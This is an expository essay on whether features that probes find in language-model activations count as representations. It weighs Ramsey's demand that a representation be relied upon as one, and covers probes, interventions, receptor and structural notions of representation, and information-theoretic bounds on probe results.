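# Decodable and relied-upon features in language models: should Ramsey's demand on representations decide which probed features count?

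## A feature that can be read out and a feature that is used

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its designers choose how it learns but not what it learns, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it has learned by studying its internal workings. One of the field's standard tools is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Probes succeed for many properties. A successful probe shows that the numbers carry information about the property, but not that the network uses that information. Researchers disagree about whether a state that carries information and does nothing else should be called a "representation".

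### Activation vectors, features and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its activation vector. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module brings in information from the vectors at other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that at every layer, leaving aside a rescaling step,

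new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the running sum, which they called the residual stream, as a communication channel shared by all the layers. Information that one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information to clear space, but nothing in the design forces them to. A vector halfway up the stack can therefore hold information that served an earlier step and has no further use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give such leftovers as an example of information that a probe may find but later computation may never access.

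A single entry of the vector seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, but a direction often does. The best-known example comes from 2013 work on an older kind of language model, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", as if one direction in the space represented gender. To measure how far a vector points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect directions reported since then for plurality, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of places. They also collect exceptions, such as the days of the week, which in two models lie on a circle that no single direction captures.

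Such directions and patterns are called "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the literature uses the word both for something inside the model and for something in the input, such as a curve in an image. It is clearer to say that the input has properties and the network has features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. That definition rules out unused features, so the question whether they count as representations could not arise. The weaker definition, on which a feature is any direction or pattern in the activations that varies with some property, leaves the question open.

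A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant. To build one for plurality, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the vector at the noun in each from one layer, labels each noun as singular or plural, and adjusts the weights until the sum is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. If it still predicts well, plurality is decodable from that layer. This process doesn't change the model, and no part of the model receives the probe's output.

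An intervention, unlike a probe, changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the network up to some layer, changes the activation vector there, lets the run continue, and compares the output with the output without the change. The change may remove a feature (ablation), replace part of the vector with its value from another input (patching), or add a chosen direction (steering). The comparison shows how the vector's contents affect the rest of the network, which a probe cannot show because it only tests what an outsider can learn from the vector.

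### A layer with two numbers

A vector with only two entries, (*p*, *q*), is enough to show that a feature can be read out without being used. The entry *p* is 1 when the noun is plural and −1 when it is singular, and *q* is 1 when the text is a recipe and −1 when it is a match report. The rest of the network computes 3*p* + 0*q* in one step, then continues with "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative.

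| Noun and text | (*p*, *q*) | Output | Output with *q* set to 0 | Output with *p* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "knives", recipe | (1, 1) | 3, "are" | 3, "are" | 0, no preference |
| "knife", recipe | (−1, 1) | −3, "is" | −3, "is" | 0, no preference |
| "players", match report | (1, −1) | 3, "are" | 3, "are" | 0, no preference |
| "player", match report | (−1, −1) | −3, "is" | −3, "is" | 0, no preference |

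Topic and number are both decodable, since a probe with weights (0, 1) always identifies the topic and one with weights (1, 0) always identifies the number. But the network relies only on *p*. No change to *q* affects any output, even setting it to zero, which erases all information about the topic. Setting *p* to zero leaves the network with no basis for choosing a verb, and flipping *p* from −1 to 1 changes "is" to "are".

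A small change to the example creates a different problem. Suppose the researcher fits the number probe on texts in which all the plural nouns occur in recipes and all the singular ones in match reports. Then *p* and *q* agree in every case, and a probe with weights (0, 1) predicts plurality perfectly. The network uses plurality, but it does not use the direction this probe reads. Testing the probe on new sentences with the same correlation would not reveal the mistake.

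In a real transformer, the zero is much harder to find. Many later steps follow, most of them nonlinear, and each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a feature that the next layer ignores may still matter ten layers later. A claim that a network does not rely on a feature is therefore a claim about everything the network computes from that vector up to the output. Researchers can't read this off one row of weights, so they intervene. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the next word and not its spelling ("an hour", "a university"). The study first identifies a direction that carries the sound, then tests separately whether the prediction of the article depends on it. The gap between decodable features and features the model uses also appears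 outside toy examples. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that both a probe and the model's output depend on flips the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that matter only to the probe.

### Two uses of "representation"

In ordinary machine learning usage, *q* is plainly a representation of the topic. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a thin use of "representation" that covers any internal state of a neural model, so the word means only "intermediate activation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, regard this engineering use as well motivated because it lets people compare and manipulate internal states without first settling what the states mean. It is also very permissive. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*,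 note that if carrying information is enough, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is.

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more of a representation than that it can be decoded. For them, calling a state a representation helps explain behavior: the system does what it does because the state stands for something. Harding ties this use to the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) observes that a street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A traveler's route depends on the first but not the second, so Yetman concludes that the map represents the streets but not the ink. The information about the ink is like a feature that can be decoded from a model but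 that the model doesn't use.

The choice between the two uses affects quite a lot, beginning with how one explains an error. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. On the thin use, the vector at "waltzes" is a representation whatever it contains, and it cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person whose glasses flip the visual scene and who therefore reaches to the wrong side. The person's visual states carry exactly as much information as before, so information alone gives no reason to say that they misrepresent anything.

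The proposed explanation of BERT's mistake works only if the stronger use is true of this model. A probe might well output "verb" at "waltzes", but if the verdict on the sentence does not depend on the feature the probe picks up, the misclassified word does not explain the mistake, which has some other source. A similar question arises in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which describes probes that recovered the state of a handful of objects in very simple situations. Even in the best case, the complete state came out right only 53.8% of the time. The study left open whether the models' prediction errors came from errors in those internal states.

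The distinction between decodable and used features also matters when editing a model. In another of Harding's invented cases, GPT-3, a 2020 model, is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell. It answers that the patient was. With "he" in place of "she", it answers that the doctor was. One hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. If it does so in the explanatory sense, changing only that feature to its "female" value should tend to change the first answer to "the doctor". If the doctor's gender is merely decodable, the same edit has no effect. Anyone who tries to remove bias by erasing such a feature is assuming that the model uses it, and checking only that a probe can no longer find the gender would not reveal whether that assumption was wrong. Lee and colleagues describe an edit that did have the predicted kind of effect,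 on a different feature. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and raising its activation pushed the model's text toward the bridge.

The claim that a model "has a concept" goes further still. Landau and Keren examine a large-scale version of this claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024. Its proponents measured which inputs lie close together in the activation spaces of different models. They found that these patterns grow more alike as the models get bigger and better, even between text models and image models, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. The measurements concern representations in the thin sense, since two models could both place dogs near wolves without the output of either depending on it. Landau and Keren therefore hold that likeness between models does not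 establish what the models represent. To establish that, one would also have to explain what the shared structures do inside each model.

Inferring a concept from a single probe is a smaller step of the same kind. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, that is good evidence that truth, or something correlated with it in the test sentences, is decodable. Saying that the model has a concept of truth also implies, at least, that the feature affects what the model writes. Even a feature that does so may not be a concept. Yetman, who argues that language models have representations in the explanatory sense, stays neutral on whether these are concepts.

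### The question

In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey asks of any theory that calls a state a representation how that state does a representation's job in the system around it. He holds that many states that cognitive theories call representations are not representations. Applied to probes, his demand suggests a rule, labeled here the "representation-reliance test": a feature counts as a representation only if the system relies on it as one.

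The words "as one" require a feature's effects to be related to what it represents. Yetman remarks that a person could use the map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map would then have an effect, but that effect would have nothing to do with streets. Likewise, if changing a plurality feature turned the model's output into gibberish, that would show only that the feature has effects. To show reliance in the sense the rule requires, the change would have to produce the kind of effect that plurality predicts, such as turning "is" into "are".

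By this rule *p* passes and *q* fails, and there is little room for dispute in a network with two numbers and one step. Large networks are harder to judge, because a property may leave traces in several places, so that removing one changes nothing, and an edit aimed at one feature may disturb others. It is therefore unclear how far reliance can be tested in such networks. Even if it can be tested, it is still an open question whether the result should decide which probed features count as representations. The thin use serves engineers well, and Baker and colleagues, who set out notions of representation ranging from mere information to actual use, decline to call the stricter ones more correct.

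## What Ramsey asks of a representation

In *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), the first chapter of his book, Ramsey argues that cognitive science has treated representations much as Copernicus treated the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the stars circled the Earth every day, and solid spheres explained how they kept their positions relative to one another. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them in place, but he and others kept the spheres. Similarly, representations helped explain thinking in the classical computational theory of mind, which takes thinking to be the manipulation of symbols, roughly as in a computer program. Newer theories include connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple units that pass activation to one another. Their proponents kept the word "representation" for states that, in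 Ramsey's view, play a different role. Language models are networks of this general kind, so his complaint also bears on their activation vectors.

Ramsey asks the reader to imagine a theory of mind without representations. It would describe an inner mechanism whose parts go into particular states when particular inputs arrive. But on one popular conception, a state that responds to an input in this way represents it, which makes a theory without representations nearly inconceivable. Ramsey takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, because whether minds work by representations ought to be an empirical question to which the answer could be no. Counting every decodable feature as a representation rules out that answer for neural networks as well.

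### A judgment call instead of a definition

Ramsey thinks that definitions of representation usually fail by including states that represent nothing. His example is a definition proposed in 1980 by Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Newell said that X designates Y for a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behavior depends on Y. Ramsey applies this to drinking a beer. His digestion takes the beer as input, and what it does next often depends on what else he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his last meal, though it represents nothing.

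Ramsey doesn't expect anyone to find a better definition of representation. He suggests that "representation", like Wittgenstein's "game", covers things that have overlapping features but no shared essence, so any crisp definition will be artificial, and rival definitions will classify cases differently. He instead describes as exactly as possible what a supposed representation does in a given theory, then asks whether that is recognizably the role of a representation. He admits that the last step is a judgment call, and says he prefers a messy analysis to a clean but inaccurate one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to draw an experimental criterion from the book, because on Ramsey's method experiments can establish what a state does but not whether doing it amounts to representing.

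Ramsey uses an imagined "representational theory of disease" to argue that scientists should care about the ordinary notion of representation. He is replying to the psychologist Herbert Roitblat, who defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience and concluded that the existence of representations was hardly worth disputing. In the imagined theory, the representations are viruses and bacteria, doing what viruses and bacteria always do. They explain a great deal, but not as representations. Ramsey concludes that a representation must do its explanatory work "qua representation". This corrects his position from 1997, when he asked only whether the notion did any explanatory work.

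Ramsey also denies that the dispute is merely verbal. Someone who thinks the word "dog" refers to cats is wrong only about a word, unlike someone who thinks dogs are a type of cat. People who call a state a representation then treat it as one, most importantly by attributing mistakes to false representations, as with BERT and "waltzes". An engineer who calls every activation vector a representation but infers nothing from the word is at most misusing it, which is harmless.

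### The job description challenge

When biologists posited genes, they specified what genes do and could then look for the molecules that do it, but representations have no such specification. People say that representations inform, denote or stand for something, and these jobs seem to need a person. A map informs a traveler. Driftwood that happens to spell "UNINHABITED BEACH" on an empty shore represents nothing until someone reads it. There is nobody inside a brain or a network to do the reading, and if a theorist adds an inner reader, that reader needs explaining too.

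The job description challenge is to explain, in physical or computational terms, what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, breaks this demand into conditions. The state must have content that does not depend on an outside interpreter, and it must interact causally with other states. Most importantly, its content must be relevant to how the system works, or to the best explanation of this. A state could meet all the other conditions while its content was, in Sprevak's phrase, "just along for the ride".

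Ramsey illustrates the demand with a theory that posits a pump in some organic process. When asked how it pumps, the theorist says only that it absorbs a chemical compound, which describes a sponge. The theorist may be right about what happens in the body and still be wrong that there is a pump in it.

A compass needle carries information about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it functions as a representation because a person uses its position to find out about directions. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what a compass is for. Philosophers have put most of their effort into explaining how a state gets its content. Ramsey's challenge leaves that question out, and he thinks scientists can answer it later. But they first need to explain how their posits function as representations, since otherwise they have no reason to call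 their theories representational. A successful probe establishes only something like the link between the needle and north.

According to Ramsey, an account of representation can fail in two ways. It can leave unexplained what job a representation does, which is his objection to Ruth Millikan's account. On one reading of that account, a representation is a state that some other part of the system "consumes" as a sign, and Ramsey can't see what consuming a sign would be inside a cognitive system. An account can also explain the job by something so common that almost everything does it. Ramsey wants to know whether describing a system in representational terms explains anything we would otherwise miss. He sets aside whether such a description is possible and whether it is required, two questions that are easy to confuse with his own. It is always possible, since even a rock can be described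 as believing it should sit still, and never required, since a physical description would do.

### Input-output and structural representations

Ramsey applies the challenge to four notions of representation that he finds in cognitive science. Two pass, and he thinks both belong to the classical theory.

Input-output representations are symbols that the components of a computational system pass to one another. Suppose a program averages some numbers by having one component add them and send the total to another component, which divides it. The second component does its part of the averaging only if what it receives stands for the total. Rick Grush explained in his 2008 review of *Representation Reconsidered* that these symbols meet the challenge because we can see the components as solving parts of the larger problem only if we read the symbols as values. Morgan (2013) objects in *Representations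 gone mental* that the point of splitting a capacity into simpler ones is that the simpler ones no longer deal with the subject matter of the whole. Morgan argues that this is how the split is supposed to get rid of the inner reader.

Structural representations are internal models, and they matter more for the rest of Ramsey's argument. His simplest example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. We can't explain why this works without mentioning that the groove has the road's shape. So the groove's content, which is the course of the road, is relevant to its job, and no interpreter is needed.

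To make "has the same shape" precise, let φ assign each part of the thing modeled to a part of the model. The assignment preserves structure if, whenever a relation *R* holds between two parts *a* and *b*, a corresponding relation *S* holds between φ(*a*) and φ(*b*). If φ also pairs the parts one to one, with none left over on either side, it is an isomorphism. A homomorphism may send several parts to the same part of the model, which suits maps better because they leave out detail.

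However, two things can share structure without either representing the other. Sprevak's example is a car's registration plate whose letters match those of a dog's name. Likeness also runs both ways, so the road has the shape of the groove even though it doesn't represent the groove. Ramsey answers that the behavior under study determines what a model is a model of. If a theory posits an inner map to explain how a rat finds its way home, the map is a map of the rat's surroundings. Morgan finds this puzzling, because it seems to imply that rats' maps had no definite content until scientists began to study rats. Ramsey only hints at a better answer, which appeals to causes. The rat's surroundings affect its map and not the other way round, and the map guides the rat through those surroundings, not through a distant galaxy that happens to have the same layout.

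### Receptors, the firing pin and the spark plug

Most features that probes find in language models look more like receptors. On the receptor notion, a state X represents Y if Y reliably causes X, or if X depends on Y in some other lawlike way. Neuroscientists use this notion when they speak of edge detectors, face detectors or the frog's "bug detectors", cells in the retina that respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots. Morgan illustrates Ramsey's objection with an automatic faucet, whose infrared sensor responds to hands and turns the water on. A handle does the same job in an older faucet, and nobody thinks the handle represents anything.

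Ramsey regards Fred Dretske's 1988 account as the most serious defense of the notion. On this account, a state indicates a condition if it depends on that condition. It represents the condition only if natural selection or learning recruits it to control behavior because of what it indicates. A broken window indicates the rock that broke it but does not represent the rock, because neither process recruited the window to control behavior. A recruited state has the function of indicating the condition, and that condition is its content. The frog's cells respond to bugs, and evolution presumably connected them to the tongue for that reason. Here the content does seem relevant to the cells' effects, since what they indicate explains their connections.

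Ramsey grants that Dretske asks the right question, but he offers the firing pin of a gun as a counterexample to Dretske's two conditions. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and sets off the round. It responds reliably to the trigger, and gunmakers put it there because it does. The pin therefore meets both conditions, yet it just passes on a push and doesn't represent the trigger. Likewise, the spark plug in a car mediates between the accelerator pedal and the drive shaft without representing the pedal. In both cases, as Sprevak puts Ramsey's point, the reliable dependency is the whole explanation, and the supposed content adds nothing to it.

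Another of Ramsey's examples shows more clearly what he counts as a representation. Someone might plant a tree so that its shadow falls on a favorite seat at the hottest time of day, relying on how the shadow depends on the sun's position. Someone else might rely on the same dependency to tell the time, but only this second person uses the shadow as a representation.

One can agree with Ramsey that a gun's firing pin is not a representation and still count receptors as representations. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that people ascribe representations to a system only insofar as they can construe it as an organism with goals. People can easily construe a frog this way but not a gun, so the frog's cells count as representations and the firing pin, for the most part, does not. For language models, this proposal would mostly shift the disagreement to whether a trained network has goals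 of its own, which people dispute just as much.

### Tacit representation and connectionist networks

Theorists invoke the remaining notion, tacit representation, when a system seems to know something that no particular state in it expresses. For example, they credit a trained network with knowledge spread across all its connection weights. Language models, too, hold much of what they have learned in their weights. Grush's review describes Ramsey's treatment of tacit representation as a mirror image of his treatment of receptors. Receptors supposedly represent what reliably causes them, while tacit representations supposedly represent what they reliably cause, such as a skill. But even a rubber band has a disposition to snap back. If dispositions were enough, representations would be nearly everywhere, and theorists lose nothing by just saying "disposition". Morgan suspects that this argument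 relies on too simple a picture of explicit representation, in which each representation sits in one place like a printed word. A classical computer may scatter a symbol across its memory, and the scattered parts then form a definite symbol only because of how the processor reads them.

Ramsey's most direct statement about connectionist networks comes from a later paper, *Must cognition be representational?* (2015). He agrees that the internal nodes and connection weights are critical to the processing, but he sees no legitimate reason to describe their role, which is to transmit waves of activation, as representing anything. He suspects that theorists call them representations partly to keep their place in the field, since many cognitive scientists define cognition as the processing of representations. Under that definition, a network without representations isn't even a candidate theory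 of the mind. As a result, "representation" comes to cover almost anything that inputs activate and that plays some part in the processing. Ramsey complains that the representational theory of mind is slowly becoming the "causally relevant to the processing ...". He proposes counting a theory as cognitive because of what it explains, such as memory or perception, rather than what it posits. Nobody would then need to find representations in a network to take it seriously.

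Ramsey's claim is conditional, though readers have often taken him to hold that the mind contains no representations. When Gualtiero Piccinini criticized the book in a blog post, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey replied in the comments that he endorsed no particular architecture. If connectionist models of the sort he discusses are correct, we have to give up mental representations, but others are free to keep the representations and reject the models. He described himself as defending representation against a "creeping deflationism" under which virtually every system has representations.

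Ramsey's pairing of notions of representation with architectures is weaker than his analysis of the notions themselves. Grush notes that the kind of representation and the kind of model are separate matters. Some theories of the brain use forward models, an idea borrowed from control engineering, to predict the effects of a command before they occur. These theories are very different from classical ones, yet forward models are structural representations by Ramsey's own standard. Ramsey treats such cases as rare exceptions, while Morgan considers them central to current neuroscience.

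Morgan also mentions analyses of networks trained to sort things into categories. In these networks, the distances between patterns of activity mirror the similarities between the categories. This is evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't meet Ramsey's demand, because the network may never use those distances. It does show that we can't disqualify a state merely because it occurs in a neural network, and that we have to find out what the state does.

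### Three things "reliance" can mean

Ramsey's examples separate three claims that people make when they say that a system relies on a state.

The weakest condition is that the system makes *causal use* of the state, so that its behavior would differ if the state did. The beer in Ramsey's stomach and the number entry *p* in the two-number network meet this condition, but the topic entry *q* does not.

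A stronger claim is that the system makes *informational use* of the state, meaning that the state has its effects because of what it carries information about. Dretske requires this. The entry *p* would qualify if training gave it a large weight because it varied with the noun's number and so helped to predict the verb. Intervening on the finished network can't establish this by itself, because the claim is about why training produced that weight.

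Ramsey requires *stand-in use*, which means that the system must use the state as a substitute for something else, and that this substitution must help explain why the system succeeds. The groove in the toy car meets both conditions.

If Ramsey is right that a gun's firing pin represents nothing, then causal use and informational use together are not enough for representation, because the pin has both. This matters for experiments on language models, because decoding, ablation and patching would all succeed on the pin. An experimenter could decode the trigger's state from the pin, since the pin's position perfectly predicts whether someone has pulled the trigger. Ablating the pin, by removing it, would stop the gun from firing. Patching it, by driving it forward without touching the trigger, would fire the gun just as pulling the trigger does.

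The entry *p* is in the same position. Flipping it turns "is" into "are", the effect expected from a change to plural, but a defender of Ramsey could say that *p* only relays a signal from the noun to the verb, as a firing pin relays the pull of a trigger. The representation-reliance test therefore has two versions. The milder one requires the feature's effects to fit the property it carries information about, and *p* passes. The stricter one, which is Ramsey's, requires the feature to serve as a stand-in, and *p* very probably fails. Harding's criteria for language models, which concern information, use and misrepresentation, are one attempt to make the demand testable by experiment.

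Receptors can still be important. A gun can't fire without its firing pin, and a feature that fails Ramsey's standard may be the right one to edit to change what a model writes.

### Whether a receptor can be a stand-in

Sprevak accepts that Dretske's conditions are not sufficient but denies that this rules out receptors as representations. Ramsey criticizes the receptor notion as an account of what makes something a representation, but not as an account of how a representation gets its content. So a state could get its content by responding reliably to something and count as a representation because of its place in a wider model. Sprevak's example is the edge detector. People's conclusions about the edges in front of them are usually right, and we explain this by taking the activity of certain cells to stand for edges in the world. Ramsey accepts this kind of explanation when the model is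 classical, and Sprevak sees no reason to reject it here.

Ramsey could agree with much of this and keep his standard, though he would have to admit that more states meet it than he thought. The evidence needed would also change. Suppose a language model tracks which noun is the subject, whether it is plural and where its clause ends, and uses all three to work out the verb. Suppose also that it gets the verb right because these features fit together as the parts of the sentence do. The plurality feature would then be a stand-in within a model of the sentence, but an experiment on that feature alone could not show this.

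Morgan's more fundamental objection begins with a gap in Ramsey's argument. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. A fly can use these neurons to stay cool and still get information from them about where the heat is, just as a person who checks the forecast to decide about an umbrella still learns about the weather. Ramsey has shown, at most, that being a recruited indicator is not what makes something a representation.

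Morgan then argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. For the best account of structural representation he turns to the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who sets three conditions:

- The structure of the inner system mirrors the structure of an outer one, in the sense of a homomorphism.
- Causal influence from the outer system establishes and sustains this match.
- The inner system guides behavior toward the outer one.

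A simple receptor can meet all of these conditions. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes mirrors the order of the temperatures. Even a device with two states, such as the oil light on a dashboard, mirrors something. The light makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge, but Morgan considers it no less a measuring instrument. His favorite example is the circadian clock, the biochemical mechanism that keeps an organism in step with day and night. The clock meets both Gallistel's conditions and Dretske's. It meets neither in a cavefish that evolved for millions of years without sunlight, because there it runs with a period of 47 hours and doesn't respond to any outside cycle that it helps the fish deal with. Plants have working circadian clocks, and Morgan reports that Ramsey agreed in conversation that these might count as structural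 representations.

If Morgan is right, Ramsey can't accept internal models and reject detectors. But Ramsey's own toy car is a difficult case for this argument. The groove in the car matches the shape of the road, but it would keep its shape if someone rebuilt the road, so the road doesn't maintain the match, and the groove doesn't detect anything. The groove looks like a structural representation that is not a receptor, unless one counts the work of whoever copied the road's shape into the car.

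Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend the distinction directly. They adopt a theory of causation on which X causes Y if, in suitable conditions, an intervention on X alone would change Y. For models, this means that likeness causes success if making the model more or less like its target makes the system more or less successful, at least within a certain range. Their main example is the map of its surroundings that a rat appears to have in its hippocampus. Cells there respond to particular places, and their tendency to fire together reflects how the places lie relative to one another. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine distorting this pattern while the rat is in a maze it knows. If the rat relies on the likeness, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases.

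Gładziejewski and Miłkowski separate what the rat does from whether it succeeds. They do so to answer the objection that the experimenter has changed only the map, so the map, and not its likeness to the maze, explains the effect. Changing the map changes the rat's route, but whether the new route leads to food also depends on the maze. If the maze changed to match the map, the rat would do as well as before. Most experiments on language models measure what the model outputs after an intervention, which corresponds to the rat's route.

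If a thermostat's strip were altered so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34, the thermostat would work as well as ever, as long as each shape still set the furnace correctly. A map with its places rearranged in this way, by contrast, would be useless. The order of the original strip's shapes does resemble the order of the temperatures, as Morgan says, but the thermostat doesn't rely on that likeness.

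Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add a second difference between detectors and structural representations, which concerns what controls behavior. A person who crosses a familiar city by reacting to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, is guided by the surroundings. If the person has never been there and follows satellite navigation, the map inside the device provides part of the guidance. Relying on detectors is like following landmarks, because the surroundings control what happens. A structural representation can operate ahead of events in the world or independently of them, as the rat's cells seem to do when they fire in the order of a possible route while the animal plans or sleeps.

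Of these two differences, the one about likeness is more promising for work on activation vectors, though it would exclude many features that probes find. A feature with only two values, such as singular and plural, has no order to rearrange and so remains a detector. Features with many related values are better candidates, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. But a crude version of the thermostat test would mislead even for these features. If a researcher shuffled the days around the circle without changing the later layers, the model would make errors even if those layers only looked up a separate answer for each point. The thermostat case is different because every altered shape keeps its proper effect on the furnace. To show that the circle stands in for the week, a researcher would have to show that the later layers compute with the relations between its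 points, for example by moving two places around the circle to get from Monday to Wednesday.

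## What a linear probe shows

Researchers have to find a feature before they can ask whether it functions as a representation, and they usually find it with a probe. Measuring a probe's accuracy is easier than saying what high accuracy is evidence of.

### From labelled texts to bits of information

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer carries the part of speech of each word. The procedure is the same as for the plurality probe described earlier, except that linguists have tagged each word with one of many labels, such as noun or verb, instead of one of two. From the activation vector *h* at a word, the probe computes

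*g*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

The matrix *W* has one row of weights for each tag, so *Wh* + *b* gives each tag a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With only two labels, choosing the more probable one is equivalent to checking the sign of a single weighted sum, as the plurality probe does.

The researcher adjusts *W* and *b* to make the cross-entropy loss small. This loss is the average, over the training words, of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit, and 0.01 gives 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. A vector with 5,000 entries gives the probe 5,000 weights per tag, so with 1,000 training words, some choice of weights would almost certainly fit any labels, even random ones. For this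 reason, only the loss and accuracy on held-out sentences count.

The test also has to use new items, rather than new responses to the training items. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss classifiers that tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog. A classifier trained on certain pictures should recognize new recordings of responses to the same pictures even if the recordings come from the retina, where nothing separates cats from dogs in general. To support a claim about cats and dogs, it has to succeed on pictures of other cats and dogs. The equivalent test for a part-of-speech probe uses words that did not occur in training.

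The loss is more informative than the accuracy, because it sets a lower limit on how much information the vectors carry. Before anyone looks at the vector, the uncertainty about the property *Z* is its entropy, H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. The uncertainty left after looking is H(*Z* | *h*). The mutual information is the difference:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*).

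Nobody knows H(*Z* | *h*), since that would require the true probability *p*(*z* | *h*) of each label given the vector. But the probe supplies its own probabilities, *q*(*z* | *h*), and its expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ *q*(*Z* | *h*)] = H(*Z* | *h*) + E[log₂ (*p*(*Z* | *h*) / *q*(*Z* | *h*))].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss therefore can't be smaller than H(*Z* | *h*), and so

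I(*Z*; *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − loss.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this bound to a multilingual version of BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). For English words with 16 possible tags, the entropy was 3.61 bits and the loss on test data was 0.23 bits, so the vectors carried at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags, or 94% of the entropy. Their probes had several layers, but the bound also holds for linear probes.

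The bound is only a lower limit on the information. If a linear probe fails and its loss is close to H(*Z*), the bound is roughly zero, and the vectors may still carry the property in a form that no weighted sum can pick up.

### Information and format

An activation vector can carry less information about a property than the text it came from, but not more. Anyone who has the text and the model can compute the vector, so anything they can predict from the vector can also be predicted from the text. The general result is the data-processing inequality: for any function *f*, I(*Z*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ I(*Z*; *X*).

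Pimentel and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. They make the mild assumption that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, provided that the network gives different sentences different vectors.

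A researcher who finds syntax in BERT's vectors has found information that was already in the text. A layer can change how easy that information is to extract. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. They also note that signals leaving the retina already carry the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes a lot of further processing to use. A linear probe's accuracy depends on the format of the information as well as its content, so when a probe does better at layer 12 than at layer 2, the likely explanation is that the layers in between have reformatted the information.

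To estimate how much information the vectors carry, one should use the most powerful probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, because it gives the tightest bound. But a perfect probe would tell us only about language, since the result would be the same for any network that preserves the text. To learn about the network, one has to restrict the probe, and then the result depends on the restriction. As a compromise, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the vectors, so a property gets a worse score if extracting it takes a complicated probe or a lot of training data.

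### What the probe contributes

A powerful probe may learn most of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the parts of speech of English words, using 45 tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, so that "table" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

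| Probe | Source of the vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

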